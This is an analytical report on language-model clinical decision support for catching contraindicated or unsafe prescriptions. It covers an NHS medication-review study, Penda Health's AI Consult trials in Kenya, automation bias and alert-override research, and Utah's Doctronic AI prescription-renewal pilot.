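Retrieval would therefore have prevented only a minority of these failures. It should work well for errors like those about Monomil XL, which the model described as containing clopidogrel for one patient, as a calcium channel blocker for another and as an opioid for a third. A drug database would have corrected all three.

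Better instructions might not have prevented the contextual failures either. The prompt included the fact that doctors often combine two tablet strengths to reach a dose, but the model still advised a 56-year-old woman to stop one of her two ramipril tablets, although no single tablet provides her daily dose of 3.75 mg. Under the prompt's rules, missing preventive drugs needed no action in very frail patients, yet the model recommended restarting all four of the preventive drugs the 80-year-old was missing.

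### Acting before finding out

For 42 patients, the model recommended an action when it should first have recommended gathering information. One was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation who was taking verapamil, a drug that slows the heart. Verapamil is contraindicated in heart failure, so the model flagged it and recommended stopping it immediately. But she was probably taking it to control her heart rate, and stopping it suddenly could let her heart race. The reviewer wanted someone to find out why it was prescribed, consider a safer alternative and consult a specialist. In terms of the five steps, the model had the fact, used it and identified the danger, but its plan for acting on the warning was unsafe.

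In another case, the model may have relied on out-of-date information. A 32-year-old woman was receiving the combined contraceptive pill, and her record mentioned a pregnancy five months earlier. The model recommended stopping the pill immediately, but she might have given birth or lost the pregnancy since then. Asking her would have established whether she was still pregnant.

The model also assumed that patients were not taking any medicine missing from their records. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription on her record, so the model recommended starting insulin urgently. Nobody with type 1 diabetes survives long without insulin, and she used a glucose sensor, so she was almost certainly already getting insulin from a hospital clinic whose prescriptions did not reach her family doctor's record. Taking a second supply as well could have caused dangerously low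 blood sugar.

In a fourth case, a 95-year-old man had prescriptions for both ramipril and quinapril, two blood pressure drugs of the same type. According to a comment on the prescription, he was to take ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock, but the model still flagged the duplication.

The prompt probably made hasty advice more likely. Its instructions did not count vague recommendations, or referrals that did not specify an action, as interventions. One of its sample answers was to stop verapamil immediately because the patient in that example also took a beta-blocker. The researchers acknowledge that asking for decisive answers may have contributed to these failures. The model also had to answer in one pass, without asking questions or looking anything up. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 42 errors an "ask" option would have prevented, and the diagnosis experiment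 in the previous section suggests that adding one does not automatically help.

### How much harm the errors could do

A clinician rated how much harm the model's faulty recommendations would cause if somebody followed them without checking. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of them, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One recommendation, to stop verapamil, could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death.

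The paper presents these as percentages of the 178 failures, but they only make sense as percentages of 147, the number of patients whose answer was not fully correct. If so, 11 patients could have suffered moderate harm and one severe harm, together about 4% of the 277. Family doctors mostly manage long-term medicines, where there is often time to notice and reverse a mistake. The same error rate could be much more dangerous in a hospital, where a single injection of the wrong antibiotic can kill.

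The model also did worse with more complicated patients. Its combined score for finding the right problems and proposing the right plan, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term illnesses, but these are so closely linked to the number of medicines that their effects couldn't be separated. Together the three factors explained only about 10% of the variation in scores between patients.

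### One run and one reviewer

The reviewer marked one answer per patient, but the model's answers often changed between runs. The researchers ran the model ten times per patient and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 1 against the reviewer's verdicts. On average, a patient's best and worst runs were 0.55 apart. Scores were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

Even the basic decision to flag a patient could change when the model was run again. The model repeated its decision 96.4% of the time when it had flagged the patient, but only 62.9% of the time when it had not. Applying these rates to the study's patients, the researchers estimate that the model would catch about 199 of the 206 patients with a problem and correctly leave about 45 of the other 71 unflagged. This would give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 63%, noticeably worse than the headline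 figures.

Seeing the model's answer first may also have influenced the reviewer, an effect called anchoring. The reviewer agreed with 95.7% of the model's decisions about whether a patient had a problem, whereas the rerun rates imply 87.8%. The effect of anchoring could be smaller than this 7.9-point difference, which the paper calls the minimum, because a model can be right more often than its runs agree with each other. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time for every patient and its errors are random, two runs will both be right or both be wrong only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

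The reviewer is still likely to have anchored on the model's answers, which would matter most when the model found nothing. A reviewer who sees "no problem" next to hundreds of entries has little reason to keep searching, so a missed danger could be counted as a correct answer. The study also had only 59 unflagged patients, so although no missed problems were found among them, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6% of unflagged patients. The 100% would have been much more convincing if a second clinician had reviewed the records without seeing the model's answers, but access restrictions and limited time ruled this out.

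The researchers also tested three smaller open models, which did worse. On the automatic score, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.46, a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family 0.33, and Google's Gemma 3 0.20. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, scored 0.24, so the training helped but not enough to match either gpt-oss model. When gpt-oss-120b was set to reason for longer than its medium setting, it scored slightly lower because it raised more false concerns. Today's leading models are much more capable than any of these and may make fewer such errors.

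### Allergies that neither could see

The prompt included allergy checks, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The study also could not have detected an allergy that was missing from the data, because the reviewer saw the same coded entries as the model. If a penicillin reaction appeared only in a doctor's notes, both would accept amoxicillin and the study would count the model's answer as correct.

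The same applies to an unrecorded illness or a herbal remedy. The study's sensitivity therefore covers only facts that somebody had coded and that reached the research data. Excluding the 23 patients with poor or insufficient data worsened this limitation, because a missing fact is especially likely to matter for them. A real service would still have to decide how to handle such patients.

A better test would give the reviewer more information than the model has, such as the written notes, the hospital's records and an interview with the patient. The reviewer could then count how many contraindications were missing from the model's input and how many the model was given but failed to use.

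### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that clinicians were using with patients, whereas the NHS test did not affect anybody's care. The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Each time the officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The officer sees a green tick if the model finds no concern and a yellow bell if it finds a moderate one. A serious concern brings up a red window that the officer has to acknowledge.

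From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, probably because somebody swapped two digits. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

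After a first month of training and adjustments, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, which meant one treatment error avoided for about every 14 visits. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference small enough to be chance. At that stage, at least 35% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. That share fell to about 20% after Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with their colleagues.

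The trial did not measure contraindications separately. The physicians chose from a fixed list of treatment errors, and they would probably have put a contraindicated drug under "inappropriate medications".

| Treatment error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Inappropriate use of antibiotics | 24.7% | 21.9% |
| Needed medication missing | 14.7% | 14.1% |
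| Wrong dose, frequency or duration | 13.7% | 14.1% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The physicians were instructed to count any antibiotic without a clear reason as an error, and the paper's examples include an unnecessary antibiotic for a child with diarrhoea, so the 59.4% does not mean that most visits involved a dangerous drug. Contraindications could be a tiny part of that figure, and the tool could have prevented most of them or none. The ratings were also rather subjective, as two physicians rating the same visit agreed only slightly better than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22).

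The tool's design suggests that it was better at catching unnecessary drugs than allergies. Its instructions call for a red warning about major interactions and known contraindications, but it has no field for allergies when it checks a treatment. It receives the patient's age, sex, pregnancy status if recorded, vital signs, test results, diagnosis, medicines and the officer's notes, so an allergy reaches the model only if the officer types it into the notes.

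Some officers recorded allergies, and one sample note says that a child has no known food or drug allergy. In another sample, a 16-year-old has a throat infection and the note does not mention allergies. AI Consult showed a green tick and suggested penicillin or amoxicillin. The paper presents this as a helpful response, and for most patients it would be. But the model had no information about allergies and did not suggest asking. One sample answer in the model's treatment instructions may encourage this, because it approves an antibiotic for a patient whose allergies are not mentioned.

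Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the trial, and at least two involved drugs that were unsafe for the patient. In the group without access to the tool, a newborn received an unsafe prescription that AI Consult had flagged in red, but the clinician could not see the flag. In the group with access, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a contraindicated drug, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. The paper does not report whether her pregnancy was in the notes, so the failure could have occurred at any of the first four steps. In three other reports, the tool could not have helped because the necessary details were never entered or the patient left before care was complete.

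OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees are among the authors.

### Harmful advice in an earlier version

Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), is less reassuring about the same company's tool. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's 16 clinics and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes.

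The two papers cover different versions of the tool. The records date from July to September 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. Penda introduced the automatic version with coloured warnings in January 2025. The new version may well have been safer, but the papers also measured harm in different ways. In the record review, physicians read the tool's advice. The other paper used safety reports, which exist only if a member of staff noticed that something had gone wrong. A patient who took an unsuitable drug and recovered would count in the record review but would probably never appear in a safety report.

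The measured rate of unsafe advice also depends on the standard reviewers use. Penda's own quality team had checked 100 cases from the early version and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 random cases would be about 1 in 3,000. Unless the tool got much worse within a few months, the team and the physicians must have defined harm differently.

The advice also followed local guidelines in all but 14 of the 1,469 records, so it must have followed them in at least 101 of the 115 records where it was harmful. The NHS reviewer found the same kind of problem, in which standard advice did not suit the particular patient. A check that compares a prescription only with a guideline for the diagnosis would miss this problem.

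In 118 records (8.0%), the tool also led clinicians to completely remove a risk that was in their first notes. This exceeds the 67 harmful recommendations in final notes, but the counts alone do not show whether patients were safer overall, because one serious error can outweigh several minor corrections. In 62% of the records, clinicians changed nothing after getting feedback. Agweyu and colleagues are concerned that clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than helpful advice.

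The paper's summary does not report how many of the 115 harmful recommendations involved a contraindicated drug, so the 7.8% cannot be treated as a contraindication error rate. The figure also counts only harmful recommendations that the tool made, so it would not include a case where a clinician prescribed penicillin to an allergic patient and the tool raised no concern.

### Whether patients did better

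In the 2025 trial, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult did not feel better about a week later, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Penda's clinics have since taken part in another randomised trial, which began in April 2025 and was designed to follow patients for longer. Michigan Public (2026), a US radio station, reports that the trial covered nearly 10,000 visits at 16 clinics, again with GPT-4o checking the notes. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, clinicians with the tool wrote more complete notes and chose more appropriate diagnoses and treatments. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious alerts to be safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool.

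However, patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar in the two groups.

Even a trial of this size could easily miss a benefit from catching contraindications. With 9,691 patients and a failure rate of about 2%, each group had roughly 100 treatment failures. Suppose contraindicated drugs caused five of the 100 failures in the group without AI, and the tool prevented all such failures in the AI group. The failure rate with AI would then be about 1.9% instead of 2.0%, a difference far too small for the trial to detect. Measuring the effect of catching contraindications would take a much larger trial, or one that enrols patients with known allergies, kidney disease or long medicine lists.

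## Whether a clinician catches what the AI misses

The common defence of medical AI is that it only advises, and that a clinician checks the advice before it affects a patient. According to Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. As an argument, the defence looks like this:

1. A clinician reviews every output.
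2. The clinician has the missing fact or can get it.
3. The clinician looks for it even when the software gives no warning.
4. Therefore the clinician catches the error.

Suppose an AI system drafts an amoxicillin prescription for the patient with the old letter. To catch the error, the doctor would have to read the draft carefully and then ask about allergies or find the letter, even though nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

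### Reading the draft

Doctors often approve AI drafts that contain errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-written reply to check. Four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty replies unedited, so in roughly another 30% of cases they edited the reply but left the error in. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

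A real service could produce far more than 18 messages. The model in the NHS study, for example, would have flagged nearly half of all adults. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards auditing AI systems instead of reviewing each output, because reviewing everything takes more time and attention than clinicians have. The first premise would not hold in a service designed that way.

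### Access to the missing fact

A doctor with the patient in the room can ask about allergies and may learn something that nobody recorded. This is probably the best reason to keep a clinician involved.

Other reviewers have less information. Stephen Cassidy's surgeons and anaesthetist could not open the shared record that listed his allergy. Like the NHS reviewer, a pharmacist who checks prescriptions away from the patient may see only the data the software used, and so miss the same allergies.

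### When no warning appears

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) was the first study to test for it with prescribing alerts. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of them clearly unsafe as ordered. The unsafe orders included drug interactions and excessive doses. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference on the same screen.

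In three of the cases, the students knew they had no alerts. In three others, the software correctly warned them about the unsafe order. In the remaining three, it gave no warning about the unsafe order and a false warning about a safe one. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

| Alerts | Unsafe orders that students missed | Safe drugs that students wrongly left out |
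|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most errors. But students with faulty alerts missed far more unsafe orders than students with no alerts, although they had the same drug reference and a clear instruction to use it. Interruptions and longer medicine lists did not significantly change this effect.

The missing warning may not explain the whole increase, because every case with a missing warning also had a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false warning may have assumed it was the only problem in the case. A version with no warnings would have separated the two effects.

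The students also had little experience, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone, so the percentages may be quite different in a hospital. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same behaviour in aviation and in monitoring tasks, where people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. It adds that the size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

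Researchers have tried to reduce automation bias by teaching people about it, letting them experience failures and prompting them to verify the output, but Lyell and colleagues report that these measures have had little success. More reliable software does not solve the problem either, because people check it less and are more likely to miss the failures that remain.

### Wrong advice from language models

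Newer experiments with language models have mostly tested the effect of wrong advice rather than omitted warnings. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's suggestions unaltered, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

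The doctors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the altered ones. Only half of the altered set contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have been even larger among those who did.

The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Another simulation, with 223 health professionals, suggests wrong advice can be worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that incorrect AI advice reduced the professionals' diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI.

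Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

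A model that cites its sources should be easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

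In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small. Physicians already inclined to believe CORA may also have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may have caused only part of the difference.

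Citations could mislead a prescriber in a similar way. A model might recommend amoxicillin for a chest infection and cite the part of the label that lists this use. The citation would be accurate and relevant, but it wouldn't show whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Doctors also dismiss most of the warnings they do get. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

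Many of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could switch off 52% to 70% of the alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug. The higher figure is risky because it counts doses from before the allergy entry, and one of those doses may have caused the allergy. Glennis Connelly had received Tazocin before, so a rule that treated any earlier dose as proof of tolerance would have suppressed the warning she needed, even if her allergy had been on the hospital's list. A dose given after the allergy entry doesn't show that the patient had no reaction either.

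Other hospitals have high override rates too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians had judged whether the overrides were appropriate. An override could be appropriate if, for example, the patient had tolerated the drug before. The ranges below come from the review's table of individual studies.

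| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 91% | 83% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |

The review's abstract gives somewhat different ranges, including 63.4% to 100% for appropriate allergy overrides. Either way, doctors usually had a good reason to override an allergy alert, but often lacked one when they overrode an interaction or kidney alert. This may partly reflect how strictly each study judged the overrides. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave, which is a good reason only if somebody then monitors the patient. It was also the most common reason in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), a study of a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2%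 of 7,098 interaction alerts.

Overriding allergy alerts is not safe everywhere. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two other Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. Among the 307 alerts that the researchers assessed, drug-allergy alerts were the type that staff most often overrode inappropriately.

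Doctors' habit of dismissing old alerts will make better new ones less effective. Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate false alerts and close them by choosing a meaningless reason, such as the default. If a language model's warning appears in a similar window, a doctor may close it without noticing that it is different. Suppose a hospital shows 8,000 alerts a month, of which 2% deserve attention, and adds an AI system that produces 100 more, of which 90% do. The share that deserves attention rises only to about 3%. To benefit from the better system, the hospital would have to make the new warnings look different or remove many of the old ones.

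Some doctors may distrust the advice because it comes from a computer. People often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies that looked for this tendency found it. It is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

Doctors trust the absence of a warning and distrust the warnings they receive, and both habits save effort. If there is no warning, the doctor can move on to the next order, and closing a warning without reading it is almost as quick. The distrust is probably learned, because the students in Lyell's study, most of whom had no training in electronic prescribing, rarely made an unsafe prescription after a correct warning.

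### Omissions and commissions in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases across ten specialties and ten variants of each case with details changed that should not affect the advice. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a scale from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the extreme rating.

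The benchmark distinguishes errors of commission, where the model recommends a harmful action, from errors of omission, where it leaves out a needed one. It covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models did.

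A missed contraindication usually leads to an error of commission, such as recommending an unsafe drug, so this 80% is not the share of errors in which the model missed a contraindication. In one NOHARM case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving it more slowly, with other medicines to dampen the reaction. Gemini's plan accounted for the reaction but did not treat it as ruling the drug out, so its error was one of commission.

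Studies of automation bias define omission and commission errors differently from NOHARM. If a student overlooks an allergy and prescribes the drug, Lyell and colleagues call this an omission error, because the student failed to notice the problem. In NOHARM, a model that recommends the same drug makes an error of commission. A missed contraindication can also count as an omission in NOHARM, for example if the patient already takes the unsafe drug and the model doesn't recommend stopping it.

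Many of NOHARM's omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The automatic marking also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often models miss contraindications. Most missed contraindications would be counted as commissions, along with every other kind of harmful recommendation.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well physicians used a model's advice. They had 101 US generalist physicians each write management plans for six of the cases. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and use anything they liked for the other two. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of the leading models working alone.

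The physicians exchanged few messages with GPT-5.4 and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding everything it suggested would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the physicians had thought of some useful actions that the model missed. However, the scoring rewards complete plans, and a physician may reasonably leave out advice that seems obvious. The comparison also measured the quality of whole plans, not how many of the model's unsafe recommendations the physicians caught.

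### Pharmacists with a language model

Two studies of pharmacists give reasons to think that human review is useful, despite the evidence above. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study from Singapore, used 40 invented cases from 16 specialties, with 91 prescribing errors planted in them. Six pharmacists reviewed some of the cases alone and others with a report from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

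The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. Among the 29 errors that could cause serious harm, they identified 66% with the model, about 1.5 times their rate alone. The model alone identified 52% of these serious errors, so even if the pharmacists accepted all of its correct findings, they must have found at least 29% of the serious errors it missed (14 of the remaining 48 percentage points).

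With the model, the pharmacists did better on every type of error except dosing, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. They improved on several types, including drug interactions and adverse reactions, a group that covered drugs contraindicated for the patient. The model may have misled them about doses because it had no access to the hospital's dosing guidelines.

The study was small, and the overall difference between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The cases may also have favoured the pharmacists, because the researchers adapted the errors from ones pharmacists at their institution had reported, which would exclude errors that pharmacists never notice.

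*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger improvement in Shanghai. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions, 62 of them inappropriate. They missed 45% of the inappropriate ones when working alone and 2% when helped by Qwen3-14B, a small open model that received the relevant drug labels. They correctly dismissed ten of the model's 15 false alarms, but also dismissed one correct warning.

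But this was not a test of contraindication checking. None of the prescriptions contained a confirmed contraindication or a significant interaction, and the model had no information about allergies, earlier medicines or kidney function. The model also flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to find one it had missed.

The pharmacists' review times suggest that they might have struggled to catch what the model missed. With the model, average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes, and it fell for all 213 prescriptions, including the 136 that the model had not flagged. Some of the saving came from not having to look up drug labels, but the pharmacists probably also examined the unflagged prescriptions less closely. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists could do this.

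### How good the software has to be

Lyell's figures can be used to estimate when imperfect software is better than none. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity. If students miss 8.3% of flagged orders and 77.8% of unflagged ones, the share they miss overall is:

missed = *s* × 8.3% + (1 − *s*) × 77.8%

The students missed 49.1% of unsafe orders without software, so the software helps only if its sensitivity, *s*, is above about 41%. In the 2018 Leapfrog tests, the average hospital's allergy alerts had a sensitivity of 98%. At that sensitivity, the students would miss about 10% of unsafe orders. The average hospital's drug-illness alerts had a sensitivity of 33%, at which the students would miss about 55%, more than with no alerts.

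This estimate is based on how students behaved in an experiment where the software gave false warnings as well as omitting correct ones, so the true threshold could be much lower. Doctors who know that their hospital's illness alerts are unreliable may not depend on them. However, the estimate also assumes that users heed nearly every correct warning, which the override rates make doubtful. If doctors missed half of the unsafe orders that the software flagged, and were still as reassured by the absence of a warning as the students were, the software would do harm at any sensitivity. That combination is probably rare, because someone who ignores most warnings is less likely to be reassured when none appears.

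A hospital could measure these rates for its own staff. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of prescriptions that the model has not flagged. The hospital could also plant unsafe orders for fictitious patients, as the Leapfrog test does, switch off the warning for some of those orders, and count how many its pharmacists still catch.

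## Renewing prescriptions without a clinician: the Utah pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions by answering questions from Doctronic, an AI system made by a company of the same name. So far doctors have checked its decisions, but the company plans for the system to approve most renewals without a clinician checking them first.

### What may have changed since the first prescription

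A renewal check has to look for new illnesses, medicines and reactions, and for blood tests that are overdue or abnormal, because the original prescriber only checked the patient's health at the time. Renewals can still seem easier to check than first prescriptions, since the patient has already taken the drug and usually tolerated it. *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic, quotes Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, as saying that after six months he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed.

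Doctronic looks up patients' prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares this record, which shows what pharmacies have dispensed, with a full electronic health record. The table applies that comparison to drugs on the pilot's list.

| Change since the last prescription | Would pharmacy records show it? |
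|---|---|
| A patient on simvastatin starts clarithromycin | Yes, once a pharmacy has dispensed it |
| A patient on the blood thinner apixaban buys ibuprofen | No |
| A patient on propranolol develops asthma | Only indirectly, for example through a new inhaler |
| A patient's face swells after taking the blood pressure drug lisinopril | No |
| A patient on metformin develops kidney disease | No |
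| A hospital doctor tells a patient to stop a drug | Often not, because the old prescription can still look active |

The system depends on the patient to report most of these changes. Someone who has developed asthma will probably mention it, but someone whose kidneys are failing slowly may feel well and not know. If nobody has tested the patient's blood, a full health record wouldn't reveal the problem either, though it would show that the test was overdue.

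### How Doctronic handles a request

The state's contract with the company is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title. Together with Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the company's page for patients, it describes these steps:

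1. The patient confirms their identity and that they are in Utah.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug, the dose and the name.
3. The system checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests.
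5. It checks for interactions, allergies and contraindications using First Data Bank, a commercial drug database.
6. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The questions cover every kind of change in the table, as well as supplements, but patients may not know enough to answer them fully. A patient may know that they had a blood test but not that their creatinine was high, and the database can't check the prescription against a result that the system doesn't have.

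The system must also hand a case to a doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is causing harm. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too. But an unnoticed kidney problem wouldn't set off any of the automatic triggers. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", and they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

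The pilot could also create gaps in patients' records. The agreement exempts the AI from a rule requiring telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. If a patient tells Doctronic about a new reaction, that information may never reach their family doctor.

### Which drugs are on the list

The list has about 190 medicines, including contraceptives and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioids, so the patient with the old letter could not get amoxicillin this way.

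According to the memo, the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, which the memo links to kidney tests, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests.

The mistake matters because it is one of the memo's reasons for not requiring access to health records. The office considered requiring Doctronic to either obtain each patient's record or give the patient a free video appointment. It rejected this partly because the riskiest drugs were supposedly off the list, and partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

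The memo also proposes stricter rules for some drugs that remained on the list:

- For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, planned operations, and recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Current laboratory results would have to be on file, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and then twice a year.
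- For long-term prednisone, the patient would see a doctor at 60 days and every three months afterwards.
- For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the patient would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

Requiring a test result on file is probably the best of these safeguards, because it doesn't rely on the patient's knowledge. If the result is missing, the system withholds the drug instead of assuming the kidneys are fine. But a patient without a recent test could run out of a blood thinner and have a stroke as a result. A short renewal while the patient gets tested would reduce both risks.

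The memo also recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide, along with better access to records and a clarified process for certain drugs. The slides don't show whether the state adopted every proposed test and visit.

### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in stages.

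| Phase | Renewals that doctors review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5% to 10% each month | Afterwards |

Other descriptions of the review requirements differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions *in each drug class*. Nonalgorithmic also describes 250 requests per group of medicines, followed by 1,000 reviewed afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases are checked in Phase Two.

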